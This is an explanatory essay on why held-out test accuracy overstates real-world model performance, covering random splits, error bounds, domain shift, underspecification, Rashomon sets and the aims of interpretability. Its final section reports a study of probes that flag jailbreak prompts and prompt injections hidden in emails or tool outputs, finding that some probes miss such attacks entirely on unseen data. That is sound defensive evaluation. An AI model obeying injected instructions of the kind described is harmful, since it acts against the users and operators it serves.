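# Why held-out accuracy is not enough: what practitioners need from a model and what interpretability can add

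## The held-out test and the needs it leaves out

In supervised machine learning, a program learns to predict labels from labeled examples. A developer might start with 10,000 chest X-rays, each labeled by a radiologist, and train a model to label new ones in the same way. Before a hospital uses the model, someone has to find out how often it is right. The usual way is to keep some of the examples out of training and test the finished model on them. The share it labels correctly is its held-out accuracy.

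People disagree about how much held-out accuracy is worth to those who build, deploy and answer for models. Critics argue that it measures performance only on data similar to the training data. Many of them turn to interpretability, which covers methods and model designs that let people see what a model bases its outputs on. Others reply that a weak test should be replaced with a better one.

### How a random split works

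The developer randomly splits a dataset into two parts, say 8,000 examples for training and 2,000 for testing. The developer trains the model on the first part only, has it predict a label for each of the other 2,000 examples, and compares the predictions with the recorded labels. If 1,840 match, held-out accuracy is 92%. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

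What does the 92% support? Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give an exact answer. For a model f and n held-out examples, each with an input x and a label y, the empirical error is the average penalty on those examples:

(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the penalty for a single prediction. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the empirical error is one minus the held-out accuracy, or 8% for the X-ray model. The developer wants to know the expected error E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average penalty over all the examples that the same source could yield. The empirical error is a valid estimate of the expected error if the held-out examples meet three conditions. They must be independent of the model, so none of them can have been used in training. They must be independent draws from a single distribution. And there must be enough of them.

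Data collected from the same source and in the same way as the training data are in-distribution, while data from another source or from changed conditions are out-of-distribution. The *Communications of the ACM* version of Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* illustrates the difference with a set of photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. An image classifier trained on some of these photographs may learn that anything orange is a basketball. It will still do well on the held-out photographs, because a random split puts the same mix of objects in both parts, and neither part contains a pumpkin. But it will label a pumpkin "basketball". The held-out score was a fair estimate of the error rate only for conditions in which pumpkins don't appear. Researchers would call the colour orange a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training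 data but not under the conditions that matter in use.

Drawing any wider conclusion from a score therefore requires assumptions from outside the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M is the measurements on a set of models F, A is the assumptions, and I is the inference that follows from both. To infer that the classifier will work in a greengrocer's shop, we have to assume that the shop's stock resembles the photographs, and the held-out photographs provide no evidence about that.

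The limit matters less to researchers comparing models, who mostly want to know which one is better, than to a hospital deciding whether a particular model is accurate enough to use. Hardt's essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another to a surprising degree, but accuracies do not, even between similar datasets.

Medical studies often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Google's *Classification*, a page of its machine-learning course, defines it as the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect. A model with an AUROC of 0.85 gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher risk than a randomly chosen healthy one 85% of the time. AUROC depends only on the order of the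 risk estimates, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged. Like accuracy, it requires only predictions and labels, and researchers commonly compute it on a random split.

### Two ways to see inside a model

Transparency is one of the two main forms of interpretability. A model is transparent if a person can read its rules or weights directly, as with a short list of if-then rules. Transparency is a matter of degree, and a rule list with thousands of entries may be harder to follow than a small neural network.

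A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. One of the best-known methods is LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). LIME takes a single input, such as an email, and makes many copies with some of the words missing. It runs the opaque model on every copy and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. It then reports the handful of words that pushed the prediction one way or the other. The explanation holds only near that one input. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) distinguishes explaining an opaque model from building an interpretable one, and recommends building an interpretable one where much is at stake.

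### Lipton's inference from demand to unmet aims

The best-known argument that held-out scores leave something out comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). The common metrics are computed from only a model's predictions and the true labels, so anyone can compute them for any supervised model, however opaque. Yet people who already have the scores still ask for an interpretation, which they would have no reason to do if predictions and labels covered everything they cared about. Lipton infers that they probably have aims the metrics don't measure, and that the sensible next step is to find out what those aims are.

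He traces the demand to a mismatch between the formal objective of supervised learning, which is performance on a test set, and the real consequences of using a model. Some aims are hard to express as formulas. For example, a hiring algorithm should serve productivity, ethics and the law, but nobody knows how to write ethics or legality as a function for a computer to maximise. If developers could do that, they would add the function to the training objective and the mismatch would disappear.

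A demand for interpretability shows that somebody wants something, but not whether the want is reasonable or whether an interpretation would satisfy it. Lipton made this point himself a year later in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), complaining that researchers keep invoking doctors who refuse to use opaque models, but that few have asked the doctors what they want. Some demands may be impossible for any supervised model to meet. If borrowers insist that whoever decides on their loan must understand what a loan is, no interpretation technique will help. People also blame neural networks for confusing essential with accidental correlations, although simple linear models do the same.

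### What a score omits, aim by aim

Lipton finds five aims in the literature: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions.

Trust in a model can mean several things. If it means confidence that the model will perform well on data like the test data, a high score is enough, and Lipton grants that interpretability would then serve no purpose. It can also mean feeling at ease with a model one understands. More often, people worry about goals the test doesn't measure. A police force may believe a crime-forecasting model's figures and still doubt the model, because the records behind it are racially biased and because extra patrols can feed a cycle of imprisonment in neighbourhoods that are already over-policed. Trust can also depend on which cases a model gets wrong. A model that fails only on X-rays that also baffle radiologists could work unsupervised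 without adding errors, while one with the same accuracy that fails on easy cases would need supervision.

Held-out accuracy doesn't measure whether a model has learned causes, because a supervised model can predict well from associations alone. A linear model of flu risk can give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether its other inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity. A doctor who read that weight as the vaccine's effect could be badly wrong, even if the model scored well on held-out data. Researchers hope only that interpreting a model will suggest hypotheses they can then test by experiment.

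Informativeness matters when a model advises a person who makes the decision. Lipton compares this to a doctoral student asking her supervisor where to submit a paper. The name of a conference may be correct but of little use to her, since she cannot combine it with what she already knows. A diagnostic model that also pointed to similar past cases would give a doctor more information to use in the decision. Held-out accuracy does not measure how much the doctor learned from the model's answer.

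Lipton's example of the need for fair and ethical decisions is software that predicts whether a defendant will offend again, which courts use when they decide whom to release. He writes that accuracy and AUROC offer little assurance that such a system behaves acceptably. Better metrics can provide some of this assurance. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) recommends replacing the single average with several measures, including worst-case error, and reporting each for the subgroups that matter. These measures would reveal a model that errs more often on one group of defendants, but because they are computed from predictions and labels alone, a particular defendant could not learn from them what to dispute. Lipton points out that European rules were about to make automated decisions contestable, which requires reasons specific enough to be proved false.

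### Transferability

Lipton directly criticises the random split when he discusses transferability, the capacity to carry what was learned into new conditions. Researchers typically partition examples from one distribution at random and then judge a model by the gap between its performance on the two parts. A small gap is evidence that the model has not merely memorised its training examples, but the test introduces little that is new. If a model is trained on X-rays, for example, the held-out images are new to it but come from the same hospital and scanner, and reflect the same local habits of treatment, as the training images. Humans generalise much further, and organisations already use models in situations that require this richer ability.

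Sometimes the data changes after a model is trained. An online shop adds products, and its customers' tastes change. If the shop shuffles two years of orders before splitting them into training and test sets, both sets will contain the same seasons and products, so the test score won't measure how well the model will work on next spring's orders.

In other cases, using the model changes the conditions it was tested under. Lipton describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that acted on the rating might withdraw the care that had lowered their risk. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) find that a prediction model can harm patients even when its measured performance after deployment is good, through what they call harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose a model predicts that a patient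 will do badly, so the doctors withhold treatment and the patient does badly. The correct prediction raises the model's score, so even a fresh test on the hospital's own data would miss the harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore want evaluations to look at treatment decisions and patient outcomes as well as predictive accuracy.

Held-out accuracy also doesn't show how a model performs when people try to fool or game it. Image classifiers that did well on ordinary held-out pictures have misclassified images that researchers altered too slightly for a person to notice. Borrowers can game credit scores by periodically requesting a higher credit limit without spending more, which improves their debt ratio. The scoring company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression, a comparatively simple method, and cites interpretability as a reason for the choice. Being readable has therefore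 not been enough to protect these models from gaming.

### Incomplete problems

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) suggest a common cause for Lipton's five varied aims. They call a system interpretable if it can be explained to people in terms they understand. They argue that people need this when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete, meaning that something that matters is missing from what the developer has told the computer to optimise and from what the test measures.

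Incompleteness is different from uncertainty because error bars don't account for a requirement that nobody wrote down. Several sensors may give only a rough estimate of a missile's position, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and reason with it. They can do the same with the noise from a small dataset.

They illustrate the idea with five situations. A scientist wants knowledge but cannot fully state what knowledge is. A safety engineer cannot list every circumstance in which a semi-autonomous car might fail, so no set of tests covers them all. A lender wants to avoid discrimination, but its notion of fairness is too abstract to encode, or it has not thought of the bias in the data. A clinical system optimises cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will keep taking the pills. Finally, two goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict, and the right balance may be unclear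 until a case comes up.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe systems that need no explanation, such as ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, all of which work without human intervention. Either mistakes have no serious consequences, or engineers have studied the problem so thoroughly and validated the system so well in real use that people trust it even though it is imperfect. The stakes in collision avoidance are very high, but a long record of practical tests makes explanation unnecessary.

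Better tests can meet some of these needs, because an incomplete problem definition can sometimes be completed. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that researchers in fairness and privacy have formally defined some of their criteria and made rigorous progress without needing interpretability. Once a requirement is defined, someone can write a test for it. The case for interpretability is strongest for requirements that remain undefined, including those nobody has thought of yet, and it is hard to say in advance how many of those will matter for a given model.

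### Three practical motives

For people who work with models, these general aims amount to three needs. The needs can arise in the same project, but evidence that one is met is not necessarily evidence that another is.

Debugging means finding the cause of a fault so that someone can repair it. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that standard evaluations detect failures but cannot explain where they come from. A high score may also hide a fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94% held-out accuracy. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no bearing on either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. When they removed the headers,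 the classifier relied on the names of prolific contributors instead. Once they could see the problem, the fairly obvious repair was to change the training data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that two models can behave identically while one relies on sound computation and the other on a brittle rule of thumb.

A robust model keeps working in deployment when the scanner is replaced, the customers change or somebody tries to cheat it. Engineers want to know whether a model is robust before such changes happen. Lee and colleagues hope that interpretability can help by identifying the kinds of input likely to cause trouble, so that developers can build tests around them before release.

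The third need concerns the gap between validation and real-world performance, which can exist from the first day of use even if nothing in the world has changed. Ribeiro and colleagues describe one source, data leakage, in which the dataset contains a signal that will be absent in use. In one dataset, the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A random split puts such a signal in both parts, so it raises the held-out score along with the training score. The metric may also be the wrong one. A news site can measure clicks easily, but if it wants readers to come back next month, it may do better with a less accurate model that gives little weight to clickbait. In medicine, external validation is an established check on part of this gap. It means testing a finished model on data from a site or period not used to build it, and it doesn't require looking inside the model.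 *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models* (van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for new clinical models, for instance with patients from other hospitals in other countries.

### The two questions

Logic alone shows that a random split cannot rule out a hidden fault, but two other questions need evidence. The first is whether, and by how much, held-out accuracy falls short in practice, including whether models with good scores often fail in use. The second is whether the people responsible for these models lack information they need.

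The second question is whether interpretability supplies what is missing, which does not follow from a yes to the first. Lipton warned in 2016 that post-hoc explanations can mislead, especially when designers tune them to satisfy the people asking for them, and that a hospital that insists on a transparent model may give up accuracy its patients need. Ten years later, Orgad and colleagues, who work in the field and want it to succeed, report mounting concern that much of its research has had little practical effect. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* compares explanation methods for medical models with models that are interpretable by design and with reliabilism, the position that a sufficiently reliable method deserves trust whether or not anyone understands it. A fair test of interpretability therefore needs a comparison group that spends the same effort on stress tests, subgroup scores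 and external validation without looking inside the model.

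## What theory says a random split can establish

Once training ends, the model is fixed, and each held-out example works like one toss of a biased coin. The model gets the example wrong with some fixed, unknown probability, which the tester estimates from the results. Lecture slides from Université Paris-Saclay treat the held-out test this way, as the ordinary statistical problem of estimating a proportion. The old and exact theory of that problem gives the held-out test a guarantee.

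### Hoeffding's inequality

Let e be a classifier's true error rate and ê its observed error rate on n held-out examples. Davenport and Romberg (2017) apply Hoeffding's inequality to a single classification rule, which gives:

P(|ê − e| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

The left side is the probability that the observed rate misses the true rate by t or more. For 95% confidence, we set the right side to 0.05 and solve for the margin, which gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 10,000 held-out examples, the margin is √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 0.014. So if a model scores 95% on those examples, we can be 95% confident that its true accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of that score. With 2,000 examples, the margin is about 3 points. The margin is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

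Hoeffding's inequality gives a wide margin because it has to hold for every possible error rate. Notes from MIT CSAIL give a more familiar margin of 1.96 standard deviations either way. With 10,000 examples, that is at most one percentage point, and about 0.4 points for a model that is right 95% of the time.

Neither formula includes the model's size, inputs or method, so the guarantee applies equally to a two-line rule and a network with a billion weights.

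The guarantee depends on the conditions that Freiesleben and Zezulka set for a valid estimate. If the examples are not independent draws, the true margin of error is wider than the formula gives. Suppose 10,000 X-rays come from 500 patients, with 20 images each. A model that misclassifies one image of a patient will probably misclassify the others. In the worst case, the test is only as precise as one with 500 independent examples, which has a margin of 6 percentage points.

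If the examples don't come from the distribution that matters, there is no guarantee. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) makes this point about the cross-domain setting, where the inequality, and with it the standard error bound, fails.

Independence from the model also means that nobody used the test set to choose the model. If a developer tests many models and keeps the best, its score is partly luck. If the developer fixed 1,000 models in advance, multiplying the right side of the inequality by 1,000 corrects for this, and the margin for 10,000 examples widens from 1.4 points to only 2.3. But developers usually look at one model's score before they design the next. The later models then depend on the test examples, and this correction no longer applies.

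Reusing test sets has done less damage in practice than theorists feared. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes cases in which researchers collected a new test set for a much-used benchmark and found that models that scored better on the old set also scored better on the new one. It also cites an argument by Blum and Hardt that reuse is safer when analysts check only whether a model beats the previous best and ignore the ones that don't.

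### Two rules with the same score

Suppose all these conditions hold. A hospital wants to detect a lung disease from X-rays, and half of its patients have the disease. Rule A predicts disease when the X-ray shows a shadow that the disease causes. Rule B predicts disease when the X-ray has a tag that the portable scanner prints in the corner of each image. Rule B works because staff take the portable scanner to patients too ill to walk, most of whom have the disease.

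Each rule is right 95% of the time. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent given the label, so that among the sick patients, and among the healthy ones, a mistake by one rule doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. On 10,000 held-out cases, both rules will be right about 9,025 times and both wrong about 25 times. They will disagree on the remaining 950 or so, and each will be right on about half of those.

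Collecting more data from the same hospital doesn't help the developer choose between the two rules. A million cases would shrink the Hoeffding margin to about 0.14 points, but both rules would still score 95%, and each would still be right in half of the roughly 95,000 cases where they disagree.

A second hospital adopts the software. Its staff use the portable scanner on whichever patients are nearest, so the tag is unrelated to the disease. Rule A is still right 95% of the time, but rule B is right only 50% of the time. The first hospital's held-out scores were correct but gave no reason to prefer rule A.

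### A bound on error somewhere else

Could the developer have predicted the second hospital's error rate without waiting for the failures? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what such a prediction would take. They call the place that supplies the labeled training data the source and the place of use the target. Their theorem covers every classifier h in a class H, and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

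e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + ½ d̂ + 4√[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m] + λ

Here e_T(h) is the classifier's error on the target, which the developer wants to know, and e_S(h) is its error on the source, which a held-out test estimates.

The divergence d̂ measures how much the source and target inputs differ for classifiers in H. For any two classifiers in H, we can compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference across all pairs. Calculating it requires no target labels, so a few thousand unlabeled X-rays from the second hospital would be enough.

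The square-root term accounts for the limited size of the samples. The number of unlabeled inputs from each place is m, and v is the VC dimension of the class, a standard measure of how flexible its classifiers are.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any classifier in H achieves. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both source and target, so training on the source cannot be expected to produce one. Ben-David and colleagues use spam filters as an example of moving from source to target, and we can extend their example to λ. Suppose two people receive exactly the same mix of email, 30% of it newsletters, and one marks the newsletters as spam while the other reads them. The divergence is zero because the emails are identical, but any filter must be wrong about each newsletter for one of the two people, so λ is at least 0.30.

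Estimating λ requires labels from the target. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough labeled target data to estimate it would not need to adapt a source classifier. The alternative is to assume that λ is small, which only knowledge of the subject can justify. In their experiments on Amazon product reviews, they ignored λ because a single classifier probably exists that can separate praise from complaint well for all products, giving positive words a positive weight whether the review is of a book or a deep fryer.

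To apply the theorem to the two hospitals, let H contain only rules A and B, and ignore the sampling term. The rules disagree on 9.5% of cases at the first hospital and 50% at the second, so half the divergence is 0.405. Rule A has the lower combined error, 0.05 at each hospital, so λ is 0.10. The bound on error at the second hospital is 0.05 + 0.405 + 0.10 = 0.555 for both rules, because they have the same error at the first hospital and the other terms depend only on H and the two hospitals. Yet the true error at the second hospital is 0.05 for rule A and 0.50 for rule B. The developer could have detected a change from unlabeled images at the second hospital, since the rules disagreed about five times as often there. Working out which rule had failed would have required labels or someone who knew what the tag was.

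The theorem is also of little use for calculating actual numbers. In their review experiments, Ben-David and colleagues used linear classifiers with a VC dimension of 1,601 and at most 6,000 unlabeled reviews for each kind of product. With those figures, the square-root term alone is about 9, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. They say they had far too little data for meaningful numerical results. But they did show that a rough version of the divergence, obtained by training a classifier to distinguish reviews of two kinds of product, correlated well with the loss from training on one kind and testing on the other.

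Later theoretical work has not removed the difficulty. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) repeats the warning that making two samples look alike can be insufficient if no classifier has a low error on both. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows how to replace λ with a cross-domain error, which measures how badly one place's true labeling rule would do in the other. This error still depends on how cases in the target are labeled.

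### Underspecification and structural conflict

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a training pipeline as underspecified if it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance in the training domain. If those predictors behave differently outside that domain, and the pipeline selects only for held-out performance, an arbitrary choice determines which one the developer gets. That choice may be as trivial as the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

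They distinguish this from structural conflict, an older explanation of why models fail, in which the best model for the training distribution has to use a shortcut. Their example is a network that diagnosed skin cancer from photographs and relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink marks around lesions they already judged cancerous, sometimes using evidence that wasn't in the photograph. A model that ignored the ink would have scored lower on held-out photographs, so even a properly run held-out test would have favoured the model that relied on the shortcut.

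When rules A and B are both 95% accurate, no combination of them is more accurate than A alone, because each is equally likely to be right on the 950 cases where they disagree. The developer could therefore have insisted on A without losing accuracy. If the tag were right 97% of the time, however, the most accurate classifier at the first hospital would follow B whenever the two disagreed, and insisting on A would lower held-out accuracy by two points.

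Most neural networks learn by reducing a penalty that depends on whether their confidence is well judged as well as whether their answers are correct. When the shadow and the tag agree, they are right 99.7% of the time, so a network that uses both can be more confident than one that uses the shadow alone, and this lowers its penalty. Training can therefore push a network towards the shortcut even when accuracy on the same data doesn't favour either choice.

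Structural conflict and underspecification need different fixes. Under structural conflict, models from identical training runs should all show the same defect, and the developer needs different data, for instance from several hospitals. Under underspecification, the defect varies from run to run, so D'Amour and colleagues looked for it by retraining large networks with different seeds. A good model may already be among the candidates, and the developer needs a way to identify it.

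Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, define the degree of underspecification as the share of a model class taken up by the largest group of models that all have low training and validation error but make different predictions on out-of-distribution data. They conclude that, without further assumptions, validation scores are not a reliable way to choose a model for out-of-distribution use, and note that other researchers have suggested the opposite. Both sides can be partly right, because in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores may rise together on many real datasets even though the mathematics rules out a guarantee that they will. Only experiments can show how often they do.

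Underspecification also weakens claims that one model is better than another. If two runs of the same method can differ significantly because of the seed, a similar difference between two methods is weak evidence that one is better. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this variation to an earlier analysis of medical imaging papers, which estimated that 86% of classification papers had a more than 5% chance of making a false claim of superiority. Including the variation raises the amount of evidence that such a claim needs.

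### An epidemic forecast

Neural networks are not the only models with this problem. D'Amour and colleagues demonstrate it with an epidemic model that has just two unknown numbers. The model divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered. The infection spreads at a transmission rate β, and each person stays infectious for D days on average:

dS/dt = −β(I/N)S

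dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

Early in an epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early case counts determine that rate but barely constrain β and D individually.

Two candidates with different values of β and D can have the same growth rate, β − 1/D. In the first, β is 0.5 and D is 10, so the growth rate is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 a day. In the second, β is 0.9 and D is 2, so the growth rate is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 a day. Both fit the early counts, and if a forecaster held out some of the early days at random, both would predict those days equally well.

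They differ once the susceptible begin to run out. Write R for βD, the number of people whom one case infects at the start. Infections peak when S/N has fallen to 1/R, because from then on people recover faster than they catch the disease. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating from the start of the epidemic gives the share of the population infected at that moment:

peak share = 1 − (1 + ln R)/R

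With the first candidate, R is 5 and about 48% of the population is infected at the peak. With the second, R is 1.8 and the peak is about 12%. In a city of a million people, that is a difference between about 480,000 and 120,000 people infected at once.

D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the model itself, so the equations were exactly right and the only task was to recover β and D. Even so, the forecast depended on the starting value of D in the fitting procedure, and two fits to the same early data had peaks orders of magnitude apart. Epidemiologists who advise governments deal with this by testing their models on forecasts and by using other evidence. For example, studies of how long patients carry the virus inform D, and studies of how often people meet inform β.

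### Equal networks with different weak points

D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a simplified neural network in which they could prove how underspecification arises. It has one hidden layer. The weights into that layer, W, are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the weights θ that turn the layer's output into a prediction:

f(x) = θᵀσ(Wx)

Here σ is a simple non-linear function. If the network has more hidden units than there are training examples, many choices of θ fit the training data perfectly, and the procedure selects the one with the smallest weights. The correct function is linear in the input, so the task is not inherently difficult.

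One paper compared networks that differed only in the random draw of W. As the networks and datasets grow very large, any two draws give the same in-distribution error. But the functions the networks compute are about as different as that shared error allows.

A small shift, chosen to hurt one network most and added identically to every test input, roughly tripled that network's error. An independently drawn network with the same in-distribution error did almost as well on the shifted inputs as on the original ones. The direction in which a shift does the most harm depends on each network's random weights, and held-out scores don't reveal it. Simulations with 80 input dimensions matched the theory.

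D'Amour and colleagues prove that networks with equal scores can have very unequal weaknesses. Their result doesn't show how often those weaknesses matter in use, because they chose the shift to harm one particular network's performance as much as possible. A new scanner or a change in the patient population isn't selected to do this, and may not shift the data in the direction where that network is weak.

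### Rashomon sets

Statisticians had noticed well before deep learning that many different models can be equally good. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. In one of his examples, described in lecture slides from Bowdoin College, an analyst wants the best five of 30 variables for a linear regression and has about 140,000 subsets to choose from. Breiman found three with errors within 1% of each other, and each gave a different picture of which variables mattered.

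A Rashomon set makes the idea precise. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) defines it, for a class of models F, as

{f ∈ F : obj(f) ≤ obj(f̂) + ε}

where obj is the quantity that training minimises, f̂ is the best model and ε is a small tolerance, typically equivalent to a loss of 1% to 3% in accuracy. Rules A and B belong to the same Rashomon set at the first hospital. Teney and colleagues regard the Rashomon effect as almost the same thing as underspecification, except that its definition involves only in-distribution data. A large Rashomon set does no harm if all its members behave alike where the model will be used.

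Models in a Rashomon set can differ in what they predict or in why they predict it. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) measures these differences separately. Rules A and B give different answers in 9.5% of cases. In the other 90.5% they give the same answer for different reasons, which comparing their predictions would not reveal. In the paper's pools of 100 trained networks, a larger Rashomon set didn't necessarily mean more disagreement of either kind, so the size of the set is a poor measure of the risk of picking a bad model.

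The Rashomon effect is partly good news for supporters of transparent models. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that if a dataset admits many good models, some of them are likely to be simple. She reasons that if a good complex model is surrounded by a large enough ball of slightly different models that are about as accurate, the ball will contain a smoother and simpler one. Noise in the outcomes makes such balls larger, because no model can predict the noise and many models then do about equally well.

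If Rudin is right, a hospital that insists on a readable risk score may lose little or no accuracy. Such a loss was one of Lipton's worries. But Rudin's argument requires noisy outcomes, such as whether a patient will fall ill next year. She accepts that it may not apply to the same extent in computer vision, where the image itself determines whether "chair" is the right label, and that complex networks dominate in vision and language.

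Choosing a simple model doesn't remove underspecification either. Ten yes-or-no features and at most four levels of questions allow more than 9 × 10²⁰ different decision trees. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022), which gives this count, introduced the first method for listing every near-optimal tree on real datasets. D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in linear models that predict eye pressure from genes. They built 1,000 models that performed about equally well on British participants, and a model's performance on that group was only weakly related to its performance on participants from other backgrounds.

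### What inspection adds in principle

Anyone who could read rule B would see that it depends on the scanner's tag, which no held-out score from the first hospital can show. To recognize this as a flaw, the reader also has to know that a scanner doesn't cause lung disease. The tag and the shadow are both patterns of pixels that predict the label, and the training data doesn't indicate which one is legitimate.

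Which features a model can legitimately use depends on the task. Teney and colleagues give the example of birds that usually appear against natural backgrounds. A model that has to recognise a bird in a street should rely on shape and ignore the background. A model that recognises traffic signs can reasonably give colour priority over shape. If both models were found to rely on colour, this would be a fault only in the bird model.

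The epidemic model shows that reading a model is of little use without such knowledge. It is completely transparent, with two parameters that anyone can look up. A forecaster who reads that D is 10 still can't tell whether the forecast is sound, but a virologist who knows that patients stop being infectious after two days can reject it immediately.

Some researchers use inspection in this way. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) plots how the risk predicted by prostate cancer models changes as one input changes, and looks for curves that turn down where they should keep rising. Clinicians' experience then guides the correction. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) propose giving experts a Rashomon set of decision trees to choose from, so that they can apply knowledge and preferences that are hard to write into a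 training objective.

The same knowledge can also help design a better test. A stress test checks one required behaviour, and D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds, each of which would catch rule B without anyone looking inside it. A tester could score subgroups separately. The original 10,000 cases include about 250 sick patients whom staff X-rayed on the fixed scanner, and rule B gets all of them wrong, while rule A gets roughly 237 right. The tester could also collect images under changed conditions, as the second hospital did by accident, or paste the tag onto an image that lacks it and see whether the answer changes.

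Each of these tests requires someone to have already thought of the scanner, whereas inspecting the model might reveal a feature nobody had thought to test for. That advantage depends on the explanation being accurate and the reader recognising the feature as a problem.

Inspection also yields facts about one model, and these may not hold for the next. *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) describes a search for high-performing models with different explanations on METABRIC, a breast cancer dataset. The search found three models whose most important genes had no overlap with those of ten ordinary training runs. A biologist who had inspected only the ordinary runs could have concluded that their genes were the ones that matter in the disease. A hospital has the same problem whenever it retrains a model, since a network that relied on the shadow last year may rely on the scanner's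 tag this year, with the same held-out accuracy.

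## Experiments that change the test data or retrain the model

Theory shows that held-out accuracy can differ from accuracy in use, but not by how much. Researchers can measure the difference before a model fails in practice. They can split an existing dataset by a factor that matters, such as which device recorded the data. They can also retrain a model, changing only the random seed, or collect a new test set and run existing models on it.

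### Leaving out a whole dataset

Companies that run chatbots and AI agents want to filter out malicious prompts. Some of these prompts ask for help with a crime, and others use role play to get a model to ignore its safety rules. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent will read, such as an email. The reported AUROC of published filters is often above 0.99. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested how well such filters work on prompts from a source that was not in their training data.

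Fomin combined 18 public datasets into a benchmark of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin ran each prompt through Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, and recorded the model's internal activations at the end of the user's message. The filter was a probe, a small classifier trained to label prompts as malicious or benign from those activations.

Fomin first scored the probe by cross-validation, splitting the prompts at random into five parts and testing on each part after training on the other four. The AUROC was 0.996. Six of the datasets come with official held-out test sets, and on those it was 0.997. Fomin then trained the probe on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUROC fell to 0.912. At 0.996, the probe ranks a random benign prompt as more suspicious than a random malicious one 0.4% of the time,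 and at 0.912 it does so 8.8% of the time.

Accuracy fell by very different amounts on the six datasets with official test sets:

| Dataset | Accuracy on its held-out test set | Accuracy with the dataset left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |

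The comparison is slightly loose, because the two columns use different samples from each dataset.

The random split overstated accuracy partly because of how people build these benchmarks. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. Enron, for example, contains only benign business emails, so a probe that recognises their format can label every one correctly without having learned anything about attacks. Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, against 5.6% for guessing. Single-class datasets don't account for the whole gap, since accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets with a real mixture of both classes.

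Fomin repeated the comparison on Google's Gemma-3-27B, where the AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.920, and on two of Alibaba's Qwen models, where it fell from 0.998 to 0.845 and 0.829. The probes for different models also failed on different attacks. When Fomin left out InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, the Llama probe detected 98.9% of its attacks and the probe on the smaller Qwen model detected none. Both probes had scored above 0.99 in cross-validation.

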